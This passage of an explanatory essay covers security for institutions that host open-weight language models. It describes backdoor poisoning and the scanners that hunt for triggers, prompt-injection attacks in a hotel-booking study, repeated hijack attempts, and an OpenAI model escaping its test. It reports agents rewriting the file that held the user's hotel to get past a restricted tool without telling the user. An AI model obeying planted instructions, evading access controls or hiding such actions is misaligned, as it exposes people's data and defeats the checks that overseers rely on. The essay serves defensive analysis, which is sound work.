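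An attacker needs little poisoned data. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a simpler behaviour, even in a model with 13 billion weights. In their own 161 training runs, models never learned the upload behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples and usually learned it from about 1,000. The result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, so an intermediary that customises a model can't protect itself by adding more clean data. It should check who could have written to the data it uses.

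### Searching for a planted trigger

Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers in a model's weights. It exploits the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers of a conversation, which can make it reproduce fragments of its training data.
2. It picks out phrases from those fragments that might be triggers.
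3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and measures whether the model concentrates on the phrase and whether its output becomes unusually predictable.
4. It ranks the phrases by how suspicious they are.

An approximate trigger often works as well as the exact one, so triggers are easier to find. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also found working triggers in most of the six models that wrote insecure code, which are harder to scan because their output varies.

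Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of backdoors in *ToxScreen*, which describes about 800 poisoned models with up to 70 billion weights. Three automated methods that search for a trigger by gradually adjusting a prompt never found one, and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead. Trying about 24,000 candidates one at a time identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the result shows that a tester can recognise a trigger after guessing it. Some of the models had no trigger phrase to guess, because they responded to a subject or a style of writing.

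Other methods compare a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that one such detector at first flagged two of six clean models because they were trained more gently than the models used for calibration. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 poisoned models in that experiment. But the threshold for one model family was based on a single clean model. A public repository that scanned 10,000 models with a false alarm rate of even 5% would have about 500 clean models to investigate.

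An auditor doesn't always need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases closely related to one model's trigger, although none of them activated the hidden behavior. An auditor could use such phrases as leads.

A host with the weights could also try to detect the behaviour itself. Anthropic built probes that read the internal activity of its 2024 models and almost perfectly separated prompts that would set off the hidden behaviour from those that would not. It trained the probes on simple pairs, such as yes and no answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, so it did not need to know the trigger. This is less likely to work on R1, which may have no distinct hidden behaviour for a probe to find.

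The same difference limits most of these methods. The date in *SilentCall* raised the rate of theft from almost zero to almost 100%, while mentioning Tibet raised R1's rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. A scanner designed to catch the first kind of change would probably miss the second. A clean scan is therefore evidence against some planted triggers, but only weak evidence against accidental bias.

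Specialised training can sometimes remove a backdoor even if nobody has identified its trigger, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes, but the intermediary could not be sure that the training had worked.

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested a defence that works without access to the model's weights or knowledge of the trigger. A small classifier checks every command before the agent runs it and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. The recommended version caught every malicious upload, with an average delay of about half a second. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, enough to interrupt about 17 in every 1,000. All the malicious commands in the test were the same upload, so this result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect other kinds of theft, especially one that looked like part of the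 requested task.

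## An access rule that holds whatever the model decides

The command monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested has to classify an agent's action as suspicious or not, and it sometimes gets this wrong. An access rule, such as Epic's permission check at Saint-Luc, uses a list of what the signed-in person may see or do, so it doesn't depend on whether an action looks suspicious.

Suppose a cardiologist asks a hospital's agent to summarise the morning's letters, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to fetch a politician's psychiatric record.

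1. When the doctor signs in, the hospital's identity system issues a digitally signed token that names the doctor and the doctor's role. Any alteration makes the signature invalid.
2. The hijacked agent asks the database for the politician's record. Nothing stops it from asking.
3. The database ignores whatever the agent writes about its authority, checks the signature and looks up the doctor's rights.
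4. The cardiologist isn't treating the politician, so the database returns nothing.

The outcome would be the same with Qwen, DeepSeek or Claude. But the rule limits the agent only to the doctor's access rights, which are usually much broader than the task requires. If the cardiologist may open the records of 40 other patients, the hijacked agent could still fetch all 40.

### Three versions of a hotel booking tool

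In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied this gap between the data a user may access and the data a task needs, using software that manages bookings for many hotels. Most of the researchers work for Fandaqah, which runs the software. Their test user had rights to three hotels but was working on only one. They counted a leak whenever the server's log showed that the agent had retrieved another hotel's data, rather than relying on what the agent reported.

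They ran 373 trials with eight models and three versions of the tool:

- In the standard version, the agent names a hotel and the server checks that the user has rights to it.
- In the restricted version, the tool has no field for a hotel, and the server takes the hotel from the user's session.
- The instructed version works like the standard one, but the agent also has a written instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

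In some trials, the user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures to use in a comparison. Others used attacks, either a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest's booking note. The table shows how many trials resulted in a leak.

| Model | Plausible request, standard tool | Attacks, standard tool | Plausible request, restricted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 13 |
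| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 36 | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 27 of 36 | 11 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B (open-weight) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

With the standard tool, the outcome depended on the model. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the fake directive in all 18 trials, while the newer GPT-5.6 models refused it in all 15. An institution could therefore get very different behaviour after a model update without changing its own code. Claude refused every attack but always complied with the plausible request.

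The written instruction reduced Claude's leaks on that request from 18 of 18 to 0 of 18. Baig and colleagues did not try the instruction on Gemini or GPT-5.4-mini, which needed it more.

The restricted tool never accepted a request for another hotel's data, although at least 24 of the 56 agents tried to get some. The test stored the user's hotel in an ordinary file, and all 12 leaks in the last column came from agents that edited or replaced that file, then called the tool again. None of them told the user. The real system uses a signed token instead, and its server rejected all seven attempts to get in with a missing, altered or forged credential. An access rule therefore needs both a tool that can't request the wrong data and a credential that the agent can't rewrite.

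Each open-weight model had only four trials, far too few to show how often such models would misuse a tool. Both models are also tiny compared with the Qwen model at Saint-Luc. These limits matter less for the restricted tool, because its refusals don't depend on the model.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) gives better evidence on small open-weight models, with 200 tasks for each model. The tasks tempted an agent to use a forbidden tool, such as one for issuing refunds. Even with a written list of permitted tools, Qwen 2.5 7B chose a forbidden one 37% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 11.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B 4%. When a gateway hid the forbidden tools and checked each call, the rate was zero for all three. The rates with the written list are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test forced the models to choose a tool even when no permitted one suited the task.

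### Ten attempts at 10% each

Even a 4% attack success rate would be a problem if an attacker could keep trying, as they can when rewording prompts to get past a filter. Someone who can plant an instruction in one letter can usually plant it in ten. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 93% after 25.

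CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured how repeating attacks affected their success against an October 2024 version of Claude. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. These attempts were therefore not independent either, and some attacks must have kept failing however often CAISI repeated them.

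With enough attempts, people have hijacked the leading models too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones. An intermediary whose open-weight model is easier to hijack than the leading closed models should therefore expect attackers to reuse attacks that worked on the closed models.

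Repeating a request doesn't get around a correct access rule, which returns nothing on the thousandth attempt, just as on the first. If the rule is wrong, it may release the record on the first attempt, so the intermediary should put its effort into checking the rule.

### Credentials, isolation, connections and approval

The hospital can also give the agent its own login, with fewer rights than the doctor's. An agent that summarises letters has to read them but doesn't need to prescribe. Software outside the agent should hold the password, so that the agent can use the connection without seeing it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords.

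If the agent runs code, the hospital can confine it to a separate computer or virtual machine that holds no patient records or passwords. If the isolation works, malicious code can damage only that machine. Isolation failed to contain the OpenAI model that escaped its test and broke into Hugging Face. Schuett (2026) cites that incident in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* as evidence that traditional security controls aren't enough for agents. The incident is also a reason to test the isolation with an agent that is good at hacking.

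A firewall can let the agent reach only the records system. A hijacked agent could still read the cardiologist's 40 records but could not send them to an attacker's server. If the agent can also send email, the hospital has to restrict the recipients too.

Such a block can also fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports three ways to make Microsoft's office assistant leak work data through an email the victim never had to open. Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic, but it failed. Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by November 15, and the researchers who found them knew of no real attacks.

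The hospital can require a person to approve payments and prescriptions. The agent drafts a prescription, and the pharmacy system blocks it until a doctor signs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agents, suggests that a read-only search tool may use untrusted web pages, but a tool that sends email, changes a database or runs code may need explicit approval.

Approval has to apply to one exact action. Otherwise a doctor could approve 5 milligrams and the agent could submit 50. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at the software company Redpanda Data that ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the request, so any change would require a new approval. The researchers did not test this part of the system.

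Organisations tend to drop human approval because it takes up people's time. In Utah, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were reviewing every order in the first phase, but that the company expected to automate renewals fully soon. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. A survey covered in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) found that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every action.

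### Rules that failed and rules that held

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 shows why an institution should have more than one rule. Customers had labelled some emails confidential and set a policy to stop Copilot reading them, but a coding error let it read and summarise those in users' own Sent and Drafts folders. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026), the customers' settings were correct, and Microsoft began to roll out a fix about two weeks after the first reports. Britain's National Health Service was among the organisations that noticed the problem.

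Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). If so, the rule about labels failed, but the rule limiting what each user could see still worked. Copilot is not an open-weight product, but the fault was in the software around the model, and anyone hosting open-weight models has to build or buy such software too.

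More often, the access rule works but users have permission to see too much. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Copilot shows employees only what they have permission to see, but that security experts worry this may be too much. A badly shared folder may go unnoticed for years until an assistant searches it. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* warns that the assistant may show staff data they should never have had access to. On the shared national system, this can include other organisations' files that someone has set to public. NHS England also tells organisations not to connect Copilot to patient-record systems.

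Database rules can have gaps too. Baig and colleagues found that 15.72% of entries in one link between two tables led to a record created by a different hotel, because hotels shared the details of returning guests. A rule that covered only the bookings table would have left those guests' names and phone numbers exposed. A hospital could make the same mistake by restricting access to admissions records but not to the laboratory results linked to them.

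Their software also relied on a handwritten list of how each table worked. Three entries were wrong, and one made the software return deleted records. They found the errors after adding an automatic comparison between the list and the live database. An intermediary could go further by creating test accounts with known rights and trying to read every table from each account after every update. Unlike any test of jailbreaks, this test can be nearly complete, because a database has a limited number of tables and roles.

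### Permitted actions can still do harm

An access rule checks only whether an action is allowed, so it doesn't stop permitted actions that are mistakes. The cardiologist is allowed to prescribe for a patient, so an agent with the same permissions could order ten times the correct dose and the database would accept it. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI, but the number still suggests that ordinary mistakes deserve as much attention as attacks.

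The rule also cannot stop a harmful answer that comes from the model's own weights, such as instructions for making a poison, so an intermediary still needs filters and accuracy checks.

Hidden data can also leak by inference. Millstone and colleagues removed email addresses from the records they gave to agents, but in four of 1,065 trials the agent still gave a correct address, which it had worked out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. Another agent searched on a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. In a hospital, an agent that can't open a patient's file might still learn the diagnosis by counting how many patients with that name take an HIV drug. The database therefore has to restrict searches and counts as well as records.

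### The cost in unfinished work

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials in simulated office systems with four closed models. Some agents were given only written rules. For others, every request and reply also passed through software that could block it or remove data. With the software, failures such as exposing protected data or making a forbidden change fell from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%.

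Much of that loss was intentional. Of the 71 tasks, 12 asked for something the software was supposed to refuse or hold for approval, and the agents completed none of them. If agents with only written rules completed those 12 at their average rate, those tasks account for about 13 of the 18 points lost. The rest probably came from legitimate tasks that were harder with some of the data missing. The share of tasks that agents completed without any violation rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Only five tasks needed no restriction, too few to estimate how much the software hinders ordinary work.

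With one of the models, Millstone and colleagues also tried having a second AI model review each message the agent wrote and replace unsafe ones. Failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, because the agent had already read the data or made the change before its message was reviewed.

Access rules can also slow a system down. In Fandaqah's software, database queries took about ten seconds for users with rights to 15 or more hotels. Baig and colleagues attribute this mostly to a missing index, which would let the database find the right rows quickly. With a stronger design, in which the database itself enforces the rule, queries took about 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels. The company hasn't adopted this design on the live system, where changing the database needs formal approval. Until it does, any code that bypasses the application's check can read every hotel's data.

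## Chemical companies that mix and resell hazardous substances

Hospitals already rely on intermediaries for other hazardous products. A company that sells surface cleaner to a hospital often buys the ingredients from other firms. European law sets out what that company must learn about the ingredients, what it must work out for itself and what it must tell the hospital.

Two regulations set most of these rules. REACH, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), covers the registration of substances and the information that companies pass along the supply chain. CLP, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), covers classification, labelling and packaging. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) explains what companies that buy chemicals must do in its *Guidance for downstream users* (2014).

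### From the solvent's maker to the hospital

2-butoxyethanol is a common solvent in cleaning products. ECHA's risk assessment committee classifies it as irritating to skin and eyes, harmful if swallowed and toxic if inhaled. On its way to a hospital, it passes through these steps:

1. The maker registers the solvent. If it makes 10 tonnes or more a year, it must also assess how people can use the solvent safely. It writes the results up as exposure scenarios, which describe safe conditions of use, such as the ventilation and the hours per day.
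2. The maker sends the blender a safety data sheet with the exposure scenarios attached. Under Article 31 of REACH the sheet is free, follows a fixed set of headings and must arrive no later than the first delivery.
3. The blender checks that the scenarios cover its own use and the uses it can foresee among its customers. It then classifies its mixture and, if the mixture is hazardous, labels it (Article 4 of CLP) and writes a new data sheet that carries over the relevant safety information.
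4. The hospital checks that its use is covered and applies the measures on the sheet. Under Article 35 of REACH, it must also give its cleaners access to the information.

If the blender or the hospital learns of a new hazard, Article 34 requires it to tell its supplier. A supplier that learns something affecting safe use must update the sheet without delay and send the new version to everyone it supplied in the previous 12 months.

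According to DGUV's *Safety data sheet*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers, a blender must prepare a safety data sheet if its mixture is hazardous under CLP. A mixture that isn't hazardous may still need one when a professional customer asks, for example if it contains at least 1% of a substance that poses a health hazard. If no sheet is needed, Article 32 still requires the supplier to pass on any information the customer needs to control the risks.

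### When nobody has assessed the hospital's use

A maker can't foresee everything its customers will do. ECHA gives two examples of conditions for spraying a concentrated surface cleaner, one for an hour a day indoors and the other for eight hours a day outdoors. A hospital whose staff sprayed the same product indoors for eight hours would be outside both. Article 37(4) then leaves the blender or the hospital with these options:

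- ask the maker to assess the use, which it must do within a month or before the next delivery, whichever is later
- keep to the conditions in the scenario, here by spraying for no more than an hour
- switch to another substance or process
- find a supplier whose scenario covers the use
- write its own chemical safety report.

The company has 12 months to comply from the day it receives a data sheet with the solvent's registration number. If it relies on its own report, it must notify ECHA within six months. A company that uses less than a tonne of the solvent a year doesn't have to write the report, but it must still control the risks and notify ECHA.

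Annex XII of REACH, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *General Provisions for Downstream Users to Assess Substances*, reduces the work of preparing the report by letting the company accept the maker's findings about the solvent's hazards and assess only its own use of it. ECHA still recommends asking the supplier first. In *How to prepare a downstream user chemical safety assessment and report*, it says a company might prefer its own report if it wants to keep a use confidential, or if it believes it can control the risks of a use that the supplier advises against.

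### Calculating a cleaner's hazard from its ingredients

*Mixtures classification* (Karjalainen, 2014), a presentation for ECHA, explains how a blender decides what warnings a mixture needs. The blender uses tests of the mixture itself if it has them, and otherwise tests of similar mixtures. If it has neither, it calculates the hazard from the ingredients, which is the most common method.

To check a mixture for eye irritation, the blender adds up the percentages of the irritating ingredients, counting those that burn skin or seriously damage eyes ten times. The mixture is an eye irritant if the total reaches 10%, according to the limits in reachonline.eu's *Classification criteria for mixtures*, a copy of part of CLP. The table applies this rule to three versions of a cleaner, assuming the other ingredients are harmless.

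| Ingredients | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8% 2-butoxyethanol | 8 | Not an eye irritant |
| 8% 2-butoxyethanol and 3% of another eye irritant | 8 + 3 = 11 | Eye irritant |
| 8% 2-butoxyethanol and 0.5% of an ingredient that seriously damages eyes | 8 + 10 × 0.5 = 13 | Eye irritant |

A blender can normally ignore ingredients below 1%, but has to count them if there is reason to think they matter, as in the last row. If the 8% cleaner has no other hazard, the blender has to give the hospital a data sheet only if the hospital asks for one. If the blender adds 3% of another irritant, it must provide both a warning label and a data sheet.

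Poisoning has its own formula:

100 / *ATE*(mixture) = Σ *C*ᵢ / *ATE*ᵢ

Here *C*ᵢ is the percentage of each toxic ingredient, and *ATE*ᵢ is its acute toxicity estimate, roughly the dose that kills half the animals in a test. ECHA's committee set the estimate for swallowing 2-butoxyethanol at 1,200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The estimate for the 8% cleaner is therefore 100 / (8 / 1,200), or 15,000. The mildest toxicity category stops at 2,000, so the cleaner needs no warning about swallowing it.

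A blender without a measured toxicity value for an ingredient must use the standard value for that ingredient's category. In one of Karjalainen's examples, this lowered a mixture's estimated toxic dose from 200 to 40 milligrams per kilogram and moved the mixture into a more severe category. Because missing data can lead to a stricter label, companies have a reason to test.

According to CLP, the addition rule may not work for mixtures containing acids, bases or surfactants (substances that loosen grease), because many of these harm eyes at concentrations below 1%. If a mixture's chemistry makes the rule unworkable, the limit for an ordinary eye irritant falls from 10% to 3%, so the 8% cleaner would need the warning.

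The result also depends on how regulators classify each ingredient. ECHA's committee considered a proposal to list 2-butoxyethanol as seriously damaging to eyes, but kept it in the milder category. If the committee had accepted the proposal, the 8% cleaner would have needed the most severe eye warning, because the limit for seriously damaging ingredients is 3%.

The makers disputed the finding that the solvent is toxic if inhaled. Their trade association, OSPA, argued in *Glycol Ethers EGBE classification* that the solvent destroys red blood cells in rats, mice and rabbits but not in guinea pigs or humans, and that no guinea pigs died in a new inhalation study. The European Commission decided that these objections did not cast doubt on the committee's analysis. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/692* (2022) made the updated classification binding on every supplier from November 23,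 2023, almost three years after the committee's last opinion.

### Who pays when a warning never arrives

American courts have had to decide who is liable when a company further down the chain fails to pass on a warning. The Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016) describes three doctrines that can protect the original supplier:

- Under the component parts doctrine, a company that sells a sound component isn't liable for a defective product that someone else builds with it.
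- The bulk supplier doctrine applies the same idea to raw materials. In California, it covers a material that is not inherently dangerous, if the supplier sells it in bulk to a knowledgeable buyer who changes it substantially, and has little part in designing the final product.
- The sophisticated intermediary doctrine covers dangerous materials. The supplier must have warned the buyer, or known that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others.

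William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe as a warehouseman and driver between 1969 and 1979. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, had made the pipe. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, to Johns-Manville. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others.

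Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn such an expert buyer, and the trial judge ruled in its favour. The Supreme Court of California disagreed and held that enough evidence supported the jury's verdict. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and at least one salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Special Electric also had no evidence that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb.

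The suppliers won in *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp* (Marshall, 2001), a Massachusetts case that closely resembles the cleaning-product example. Three chemical companies made or supplied solvents for Gotham, an ink manufacturer. Gotham mixed three of the solvents in equal parts to make a cleaning solvent and issued its own data sheet for it. In 1989, a worker was pumping toluene into a rusty, uncleaned drum when a static spark caused an explosion that killed two people.

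The suppliers had warned Gotham about static and reusing drums. Gotham owned grounding equipment and trained its staff. The training was lax, but there was no evidence that the suppliers knew this. The jury cleared the suppliers, and the court upheld the verdict. Marshall, the state's chief justice, reasoned that toluene is used in petrol as well as ink, and that a duty to warn every eventual user directly would be "crushingly" burdensome.

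A supplier that sells in bulk can still be found liable. In *Tilton v. Union Oil Company of California*, a worker was injured when he used a torch to open a drum that still contained some toluene. An appeals court ordered a new trial so that the jury could consider the bulk supplier doctrine, and the second jury found against the supplier anyway.

Taken together, these rulings leave the original supplier exposed in four situations:

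- The material itself was contaminated or otherwise defective.
- The supplier gave no adequate warning, and the buyer was not expert enough to know about the specific danger.
- The supplier ignored signs that the buyer might not warn others.
- The supplier helped to build its component into the product, and that work caused the defect.

California's chief justice, Tani Cantil-Sakauye, agreed that Special Electric was liable but thought the new rule was too generous to suppliers, because it lets a supplier stay silent if its buyer *should* know about a danger, and each company in the chain could make the same assumption about the next. A warning in a sales contract costs almost nothing. She also thought that, with advances in information technology, suppliers could probably now reach the people who use the final product.

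None of these cases involved AI, and a court would first have to decide whether downloaded weights count as a product. But the distinction in *Webb* between general and specific knowledge would matter to an intermediary. A hospital already knows that language models make mistakes, so a model card with only a general warning about harmful content adds little. But the hospital may well not know that a particular model reveals secrets in its reasoning trace or has a well-known jailbreak. Under the court's reasoning, a developer that knew about such a fault and didn't disclose it would have a weak argument that it relied on the hospital.

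The severity of the risk and the difficulty of warning people directly also matter. The difficulty of warning people favours Alibaba, which has no way to contact the patients at Saint-Luc. But few hospitals know as much about language models as Johns-Manville knew about asbestos, which weighs against Alibaba.

### Chemical rules that could apply to models

The rules on passing information down the supply chain would be the easiest to apply to AI models. Every safety data sheet gives the same facts under the same headings, whereas model cards vary widely and many omit how the developer tested for safety. A company that blends a hazardous mixture must also name any ingredient that makes up at least 0.1% of it and is in the same inhalation category as 2-butoxyethanol, according to limits reproduced by reachonline.eu. Under a similar rule, Anysphere would have had to name Kimi K2.5 when it launched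 Composer 2.

The rule on unassessed uses would also make sense for models. Microsoft says MAI-DS-R1 is not intended for medical advice. Under a rule like Article 37(4), a hospital that wanted to use it that way would have to assess the risks itself and notify a public agency. AWS's policy already requires its customers to assess risks when a model affects health decisions, but only by contract, and no agency receives the results.

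There are also no agreed tests for models, partly for institutional reasons. The two research groups that tested the same distilled R1 model got very different results, and no committee has the authority to settle the difference the way ECHA's committee did for 2-butoxyethanol.

However, a committee for models would have to work much faster. Three years is tolerable for a solvent, because 2-butoxyethanol will be the same substance decades from now, but MAI-DS-R1 had disappeared from OpenRouter within about eight months of its release.

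A chemical maker that recalls a substance knows whom it has supplied and can ask for unused drums back, and any drums it misses will eventually be used up. The developer of an open-weight model often can't tell who is running it, and copies of the model can be used indefinitely. But an intermediary can withdraw a model from its own users faster than a chemical blender can collect bottles from hospital wards, because those users all depend on copies the intermediary controls. Knowing which products contain the model and having a replacement ready is harder.

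### Hazards that a recipe does not reveal

A host has all of a model's weights, so in one respect it knows the model's composition better than a chemical blender knows the composition of its cleaning product. But the host has no rule like the 10% limit for identifying hazards from those weights, and a list of the training data would not provide one.

Chemical recipes can be incomplete too. The formula for Webb's pipe did not include crocidolite, which ended up in the pipe because Johns-Manville recycled scraps of other products. Similarly, developers train models on text from other models and do not always disclose it. A laboratory can test a piece of pipe for crocidolite, although the heparin case showed that testing works only if someone thinks to look for the right contaminant. For many faults in a model, there is no equivalent measurement.

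Chemical and AI hazards also differ in how dose affects harm. Diluting a solvent makes each splash less harmful, and the formulas show by how much. But a model's answer explaining how to make a weapon is just as harmful if the model also gives a thousand harmless answers. Attack success rates measure how often safeguards fail, but not how much harm each failure does. Access rules are closer to the chemical approach because, like ventilation or gloves, they limit what a hazard can reach without changing the hazard itself.

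The effects of mixing are also much harder to predict for AI models than for chemicals. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on everyday conversations weakened its refusals far more than training it on school mathematics did, which no formula would have predicted. Harmless-looking chemicals can also be dangerous together, as when bleach mixed with an acidic cleaner releases chlorine gas, but chemists understand that reaction and the bottle can carry a warning against it. An intermediary that combines a model with new training data, a filter and a set of tools has to test the finished system.

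The comparison is weakest when users deliberately look for faults. People can misuse a solvent, but they can't lower the temperature at which it catches fire. Users can get past a model's safeguards and filters by trying one request after another, as McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack showed. A chemical test also usually stays valid until the recipe changes, while a model can become less safe overnight, with no change to its weights, because somebody has published a new jailbreak.

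A data sheet for a model would therefore go out of date much sooner than one for a solvent. The duty to update the sheet would be the most useful part of Article 31 to copy. If a new jailbreak counted as new information about a hazard, a host that learned of one would have to tell every customer it had supplied in the past year.

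## The contaminated heparin of 2007 and 2008

Millions of Americans receive heparin each year to prevent blood clots, many of them during dialysis or heart surgery. In late 2007 and early 2008, the American company Baxter sold heparin that contained a cheap imitation of the drug. The batches had passed the required tests, but hundreds of patients had severe reactions and some died. An intermediary that serves a downloaded model is in a similar position to Baxter, because it depends on something it did not make and cannot fully inspect.

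### From pig intestines to Baxter's vials

Manufacturers extract heparin from the lining of pig intestines, and more than half of the world's supply starts in China. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, and the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) describe how the ingredient reached Baxter:

1. Small workshops in Chinese villages extracted crude heparin from the intestines.
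2. Consolidators bought batches from many workshops and mixed them.
3. A plant called Changzhou SPL purified the crude heparin into the active ingredient. It was a joint venture between the American company Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL) and Techpool, a Chinese consolidator.
4. Baxter turned the ingredient into injections and sold them to hospitals and clinics.

The imitation was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which is made by attaching extra sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, an inexpensive food supplement. Like heparin, OSCS slows clotting. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that OSCS cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. A supplier that replaced a fifth of its heparin with OSCS would have cut its cost per kilogram to about $1,600.

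Investigators never found out who contaminated the heparin. FDA investigators suspected Chinese makers of crude heparin, but Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and refused to allow a criminal investigation there. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later laboratory study, supports the FDA's suspicion and concludes that somebody deliberately adds oversulfated contaminants in the first steps of production.

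Companies had kept samples of old batches, and when they tested these in 2008, they found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006. It had been in the supply for about 20 months before anyone noticed. An intermediary that keeps old versions of its models and filters could test them retrospectively in the same way.

### The plant that the FDA did not inspect

In 2004 Baxter asked the FDA for permission to switch from SPL's plant in Wisconsin to its new one in Changzhou. An FDA chemist requested an inspection but picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". The chemist also entered the correct reference numbers, but the software did not check them against the name. The FDA had inspected Changzhou Pharmaceutical's plant in 2002, for two much simpler drugs, so it approved Baxter's request without a new inspection.

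The missed inspection probably did not cause the disaster. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Congress in April 2008 that the contamination seemed to have begun long after 2004. The FDA had also traced OSCS to 12 Chinese companies, so a visit to one plant would not have stopped it. The subcommittee's staff agreed that inspectors could not have found OSCS in 2004, but thought they might have found other signs of trouble.

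Baxter's own audit is more troubling. Its auditors visited the plant in September 2007 and reviewed how it handled incoming materials. Five months later, FDA inspectors found that the plant had no adequate system for evaluating crude heparin or its suppliers. Either the plant had deteriorated quickly or the auditors were, in the words of the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, "less than competent". A hospital that accepts a software company's review of a model likewise can't easily tell whether the review was careful.

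### A recall that had to wait

Doctors and health officials noticed patients' reactions before any laboratory detected the contamination. In early January 2008, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned that dialysis patients were having severe allergic-type reactions. Investigators first suspected a medical device. The CDC then compared 21 clinics that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found the reactions were associated with Baxter's heparin.

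Baxter began recalling nine batches on January 17. In February it wanted to recall almost all its heparin, but the FDA asked it to wait because Baxter supplied about half of the American market and the other main supplier, APP, could not immediately make up the difference. The FDA left the suspect drug on the market for about three weeks and advised doctors who had no alternative to give the lowest dose they could, slowly, and to watch the patient closely. Baxter expanded the recall at the end of February. A company that needs six months to replace a model, as DoorDash might, could similarly have to choose between using a faulty model and having none.

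### How many people died

Nobody knows exactly how many deaths OSCS caused, and the published figures count different things:

- The subcommittee's staff put the number of deaths associated with contaminated heparin at 81 or more in April 2008.
- Members of the House used a figure of 149 in a 2016 letter to the FDA, according to Brennan (2016), in *Congressmen Slam FDA’s Handling of Investigation Into Tainted Chinese Heparin*.
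- FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 246 deaths reported after patients received heparin between January 2007 and May 2008, whatever the cause.
- The FDA examined 94 death reports in detail and judged that heparin was the probable or likely cause of three, but it did not know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin.

The last figure reflects missing information more than a lack of harm. Only 13 of the 94 reports included the batch number, and many of the patients were already very ill. An institution investigating a model's mistakes would have the same trouble if it did not record which version of the weights, filter and instructions produced each answer.

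From February to October 2007, the FDA received reports of about 11 deaths a month among heparin patients. For the five months from November, the total was 197, about 140 more than at the earlier rate. That excess is probably larger than the number of deaths OSCS caused, because the totals include duplicates and news of the recall must have prompted more people to file reports.

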